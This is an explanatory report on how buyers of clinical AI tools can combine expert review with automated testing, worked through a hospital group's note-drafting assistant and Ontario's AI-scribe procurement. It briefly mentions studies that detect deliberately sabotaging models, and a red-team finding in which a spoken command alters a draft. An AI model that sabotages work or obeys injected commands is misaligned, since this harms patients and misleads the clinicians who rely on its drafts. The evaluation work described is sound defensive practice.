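Disagreement between experts is much better documented. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. They rarely disagreed about clearly good answers, but split on 38.5% of those in the lowest quality group. The researchers measured quality from the physicians' own votes, which exaggerates this pattern, but a stricter check still found a weaker version of it. Outside AI, pathologists who read breast biopsies agreed about 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on borderline abnormalities.

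Differences between individual physicians, such as unusual strictness or leniency, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. The hospital group should therefore give reviewers the recording and the relevant parts of the patient's record, though this will remove only a small part of the disagreement, since missing information explained about 3% of it.

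HealthBench physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts, so these figures don't show how much experts disagree about severity. Two doctors could agree that a draft omits an allergy but disagree about whether that should stop the purchase. OpenAI's researchers list perceived severity and risk tolerance among the likely causes of disagreement, but nobody in these studies measured them separately.

None of the studies here measured whether a polished demonstration sways expert reviewers. The dietitians and psychologists preferred short, plain answers to long ones, which suggests that detail didn't easily impress them. But they were comparing anonymous text in a survey, without a salesperson present.

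Evidence on whether experts judge less accurately outside their own field is also weak. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, and they say they could have missed a real effect. They also measured disagreement rather than mistakes. For example, a cardiologist and a dermatologist might agree that a psychiatric note looks fine because neither knows what is missing.

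### Cost and time

Studies rarely report the cost of both expert review and automated testing for the same task. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, published in 2026, describes manual red teaming as slow and expensive but gives no figures. The available figures come from separate studies.

| Work | Human cost or time | Software cost or time |
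|---|---|---|
| Judging 25 pairs of health answers | $75 per expert, or $3 a pair | Not reported |
| Auditing records for sabotage | Up to 90 minutes each, or 156 hours for 104 audits | Not reported |
| Finding three saboteurs among five models | Two hours | About 2,100 test conversations; cost not reported |
| One automated attack on a vulnerable computer system | Not tested | Minutes, and roughly $0.30–$0.60 |

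The last row comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, a 2026 study of 400 automated attacks. The study took its price from a similar tool. At that price, 100 repeat runs would cost $30 to $60, so a buyer could afford to measure how often an attack succeeds instead of relying on one attempt.

Software also changes how people spend their time. The researcher looking for saboteurs needed only two hours because the tool had ranked the 2,100 conversations for him. Reading all of them at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours.

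The price of running a test doesn't include the work of preparing it. HealthBench's cheap automated scoring depends on criteria and verdicts from 262 physicians. The Nigerian bank tests were also cheap to run, but one person had to score the fraud responses by hand. For the hospital group, the first automated test of the assistant could cost more than a small review by doctors, because doctors would have to write the cases and check the judge. The group would save money when it reran the test after each update.

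## How should a buyer combine the two?

A buyer should use experts or software for each question, depending on which can answer it, and use both where each is likely to catch faults the other misses. The buyer also has to decide which to use first, because rejecting a model or vendor early makes the remaining checks unnecessary.

### Dividing up the questions

| Question | Who should answer it | Reason |
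|---|---|---|
| How will the vendor use our data? | Experts | The answer is in contracts and data-flow documents, and a model's outputs rarely show whose data trained it |
| Which model are we getting? | Both | Software can compare the service with a trusted copy, but a person has to obtain the supply contract and question the vendor about differences |
| Can it produce harmful output? | Both | Clinicians know what would cause harm, and software can try thousands of prompts |
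| Is it accurate in our own work? | Both, led by experts | Software can count missing facts, but clinicians have to choose the cases and watch colleagues use the drafts |
| Can someone misuse or hijack it? | Both, with software making most of the attempts | Attacks often need many tries, but a security specialist has to judge what a successful one could reach |
| Is the vendor reliable? | Experts | The evidence is in accounts, past incidents and other customers' experience |
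| Does it still work after an update? | Software first, then experts | Software can rerun every case overnight, so clinicians need to read only the drafts that got worse |

The buyer needs a rule for when expert review and automated evaluation disagree. A confirmed serious fault should count no matter who or what found it, and a good average score shouldn't cancel it. An expert's good impression shouldn't cancel a measured error rate either. If software flags a draft that a doctor considers fine, she should listen to the recording before overruling the software.

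### Which should come first?

Suppose 12 vendors offer the hospital group a note-drafting assistant, and a full expert review takes 40 hours per product. Reviewing all 12 would take 480 hours. If an automated test eliminates eight of them first, the experts need only 160 hours. Screening first works well when there are many candidates, the requirement is clear and the buyer already has a suitable test. An unsuitable test could eliminate the best product before any doctor sees it.

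Software can also direct experts' attention within a single review. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies decisions in which software assesses every factor and people assess only some. The buyer can choose those factors in advance or base the choice on the software's results. For the assistant, doctors could check the allergies in every sampled draft, or read only the drafts that the scorer flagged. The second method saves more time, but nobody checks the drafts that weren't flagged, so doctors should also read some of those chosen at random.

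Experts should scope the evaluation first when the right answer depends on local knowledge or judgement. In the Nigerian bank tests, for example, a local specialist corrected the answer key.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a careful way to combine expert review with automated evaluation. Experts first apply a written standard. If they disagree too often, senior experts look for ambiguous wording and revise it. Once the experts agree often enough, the researchers test whether a model judge reaches the same verdicts, with a target F1 score above 0.70. That target would be too low for detecting missing allergies, since a judge with as many false alarms as misses could score 0.70 while missing 30% of the dangerous drafts.

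Experts can also set the pass mark for an automated score. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines rules for releasing AI-written answers. One rule gave the AI up to ten attempts and released an answer only if an automated checker gave it the maximum score. The researchers found limits to relying on high scores alone, and used expert verdicts to determine which rules were reliable enough. This took 1,000 to 5,000 expert evaluations, more than most hospitals could afford.

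For most buyers, it is sensible to alternate between expert review and automated evaluation. The hospital group can begin with questions that a vendor can answer in one email, such as whether it will sign the required privacy agreement. Doctors then spend half a day defining serious errors and choosing cases. Software screens the remaining products, and experts fully review the two or three that do best.

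### When does a second check help?

Suppose a buyer uses both automated tests and expert review, and rejects any product that fails either one. In this invented example, 10% of the products on the market have a disqualifying fault. Automated tests miss 40% of the faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound products. Expert review misses 30% and wrongly rejects 15%.

Out of 2,000 products, 200 would be faulty and 1,800 sound. The tests would pass 40% of the faulty ones, or 80, and 90% of the sound ones, or 1,620. The chance that a product that passes is faulty is therefore:

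80 ÷ (80 + 1,620) = 4.7%

If the experts' errors are independent of the tests' errors, the experts miss 30% of those 80 faulty products, or 24. They also pass 85% of the 1,620 sound ones, or 1,377. The chance that a product that passes both checks is faulty falls to 24 ÷ (24 + 1,377) = 1.7%.

Now suppose that faults the tests miss are also hard for experts to find, so experts miss 70% of them. Then 56 faulty products pass both checks, and the chance that a product that passes both is faulty is 56 ÷ (56 + 1,377) = 3.9%.

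| Checks used | Faulty products that pass | Sound products that pass | Chance that a passing product is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Tests alone | 80 | 1,620 | 4.7% |
| Experts alone | 60 | 1,530 | 3.8% |
| Both, with independent errors | 24 | 1,377 | 1.7% |
| Both, with overlapping errors | 56 | 1,377 | 3.9% |

The experts are equally good in the last two rows, missing 60 faulty products in each, but in the last row the tests also miss 56 of those 60. In that case, adding the tests stops only four more faulty products than using experts alone, rejects 153 more sound ones, and makes the products that pass no safer.

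With these figures, adding tests to expert review makes a passing product safer only if experts miss fewer than 67.5% of the faults that the tests missed. The calculation also assumes that the two checks reject sound products independently of each other. If the experts would also reject every sound product that the tests reject, the final figure would be 3.5% instead of 3.9%, which is still a very small gain over expert review alone.

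Wrongly rejecting a good product matters little if several other good ones remain. But if only one vendor can connect to the hospital's record system, a wrong rejection could leave doctors typing for another year. The group might then investigate a failed check before deciding whether to reject the product.

### Why both checks miss the same faults

Experts and software make some of the same errors when they rely on the same information. Suppose the speech recogniser gets a dose wrong, and both the scorer and the doctor check the draft against the resulting transcript. The draft matches the transcript, so both pass it. The doctor would have caught the error if she had listened to the recording.

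The vendor's documents can cause the same problem. If the vendor leaves a subcontractor off its list, a reviewer won't ask about that company and a security tester won't test the connection to it. Shared test cases can cause it too. If every case involves an adult speaking clear English, neither review by doctors nor automated testing will show what happens when a parent speaks for a child.

Experts may also be less likely to look for a fault after seeing a good automated score. The hospital group can reduce the overlap by hiding the scores from doctors until they have given their verdicts. It can also have doctors choose some cases the software team hasn't seen, and use different sources for the two checks where possible.

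The group can estimate the remaining overlap by planting 40 serious errors in good drafts. Suppose the software misses 16. If doctors miss about five of those, the two checks' errors look independent, but if they miss 11, the second check adds little. A test this small gives only a rough estimate, but reading the missed drafts should show what kind of case both checks need.

### Matching the effort to the risk

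A buyer should require more evidence when the potential harm is greater. Uduimoh and colleagues propose three tiers of testing for Nigerian financial companies and want regulators to match the tier to the risk. The lowest tier tests accuracy on local material. The middle tier adds attempts to obtain harmful output under different instructions, and the highest adds verification by someone independent of both the developer and the buyer.

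A hospital could link similar tiers to its impact grades, so that a meeting scheduler gets an afternoon's trial and the note-drafting assistant gets local tests and a trial with doctors.

A small hospital needs the same evidence about a product as a large one. If it can't produce that evidence itself, it can limit the product to a few users, wait for better evidence or share the work with others.

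### Sharing a review

Much of a vendor review is the same for every buyer. Twenty small hospitals can share one review of a vendor's accounts and security report, and together they have a better chance of getting a reluctant vendor to answer questions. They can also share test software. Uduimoh and colleagues suggest a shared African repository of evaluation tools, with restricted access to material that could help fraudsters.

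The main objection to sharing a review is that one mistake then affects every buyer. Suppose 50 hospitals each review a faulty product separately, and each has a 30% chance of missing the fault. About 15 would install it, and the other 35 could warn them. If all 50 rely on one equally good review, there is a 30% chance that all of them install it. The average number of hospitals affected is the same, but there may be nobody left to warn them. Buyers who share a review can afford better experts, which makes a mistake less likely but doesn't reduce its effects.

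Ontario tried a shared review of products like the hospital group's assistant. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, created a list of approved vendors for doctors and other health professionals, who could still buy from vendors not on the list. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings. Vendors produced notes from the recordings without the evaluators watching, and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes.

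Medical professionals then found errors in the notes from all 20 products that the agency later approved. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, in some cases reporting "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed important details about mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The experts had found the faults, but the scoring gave their findings little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score on any single criterion at this stage. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security controls and bias controls would have lost only 93 points and could still have passed.

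The agency also relied on many unverified vendor claims. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside security report or certificate, and nobody independently checked the claim that data stayed in Canada. More reviewers reading the same statements would have made the overlapping errors described above.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use these products, explain in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* why this mattered. Doctors had received assurances that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and secure storage. Those who believed this had less reason to run their own checks. Raza and Spithoff call for independent verification by the agency or an outside body instead of vendors' own reports.

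Other doctors, quoted by the medical publisher JMIR, say that the assistants are accurate when combined with a doctor's review. They may well be right, and notes from two recordings can't establish an error rate for ordinary clinics, but the review depends on doctors reading the drafts. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the software was not required to make doctors confirm that they had read them, and recommended adding this requirement. The Auditor General also recommended live demonstrations and minimum scores for security, accuracy and bias. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly agreed with the other.

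Small hospitals can get most of the benefit of a shared review if they share the evidence and each makes its own decision. The shared file should include the failed cases and the assumptions as well as the verdict. Each hospital then runs a small test with its own doctors and patients and reports any new fault to the others. These local tests are the best protection against every hospital making the same mistake, because they use evidence the central reviewers didn't have.

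### The hospital group's decision

The group has finished its review of the note-drafting assistant. It grades the product Medium impact and adds a bias assessment because of the doubts about accents. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | Result | What the group does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor review | The contract bars training on the group's data, but nobody has verified that the vendor deletes its backups | Requires an outside assessor's report within 90 days |
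| Automated test of 1,000 transcripts | Doctors confirm four serious errors among the flagged drafts; the scorer catches about 80% of planted errors | Estimates five serious errors in 1,000 drafts, exactly the agreed limit, and starts small |
| Blind comparison of 120 ordinary consultations | One serious error in the drafts and two in doctors' typed notes | Sees no sign that the drafts are worse, but has too few errors to be sure |
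| 80 difficult consultations | Serious errors in four of the 20 that used an interpreter | Excludes consultations with interpreters |
| Red teaming | A spoken command alters a draft; the attack fails after the vendor's fix | Repeats the attack after every update |
| Six-week trial with 12 doctors | No serious errors in 300 signed notes, though doctors signed 6% of drafts too quickly to have read them | Keeps measuring reading time |

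The evidence supports a limited approval. With only four confirmed errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per 1,000 drafts. By the 3/n rule, finding no serious errors in 300 signed notes is still compatible with a true serious-error rate as high as 1%.

Dr Helen Osei, the group's chief medical officer, makes the decision. She didn't request the assistant, and the clinic manager who did can advise her but can't sign. She approves it for 12 months on these conditions:

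- **Use:** The 12 trained doctors may use it in two adult outpatient clinics, for consultations in English without an interpreter.
- **Powers:** It may draft notes but may not suggest diagnoses or doses, or change a prescription.
- **Patients:** Doctors tell patients about the recording and type the note themselves if a patient refuses.
- **Data:** Approval ends if the backup report doesn't arrive within 90 days or shows that the vendor keeps recordings for longer than agreed.
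- **Errors:** Use stops if reviewers find two serious errors in any 100 signed notes, if one error leads to the wrong treatment, or if doctors sign a tenth of their drafts too quickly to have read them.

If each of the 12 doctors writes 15 notes a day, they will produce 180 in total. At the estimated rate, about one draft a day will contain a serious error, so the approval depends heavily on doctors correcting the drafts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI used in hiring, treats human oversight as weak evidence unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. Dr Osei therefore forbids the clinics to use the time saved to see extra patients. Doctors may discard any draft, and they can replay the recording before they sign.

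The repeat tests follow Brundage and colleagues' advice for auditing developers, which is to do periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, do extra reviews after major events, and use continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly. The Health Sector Coordinating Council likewise advises hospitals to automate as much retesting as they can, because AI products may change more often than other software.

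| When | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Software measures how long doctors spend on each draft and how much they change | Quality team |
| Every week | Compare 25 signed notes with their recordings, before the vendor deletes them | Doctors from other clinics |
| Before each update goes live | Rerun the 1,000 transcripts and the known attacks, and read every draft that got worse | IT staff and two doctors |
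| Immediately after each update | Check the privacy and security settings | IT staff |
| Every year, and before renewing the contract | Review the vendor's finances, suppliers, security and contract, and grade the impact again | Security and compliance staff |

The weekly check takes about four hours at ten minutes a note. After 12 weeks it will have covered another 300 notes. If those are clean too, the group will have 600 clean notes and can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of signed notes contain a serious error. Dr Osei can then consider extending the approval to similar adult clinics. Children's clinics and consultations with interpreters would need their own tests.

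The head of quality can suspend the assistant at once without asking Dr Osei, but only Dr Osei can restore it. Some changes, such as a new language model, void the approval. If Dr Osei leaves, her successor has 30 days to read the file and sign the approval again. Otherwise, doctors go back to their templates.
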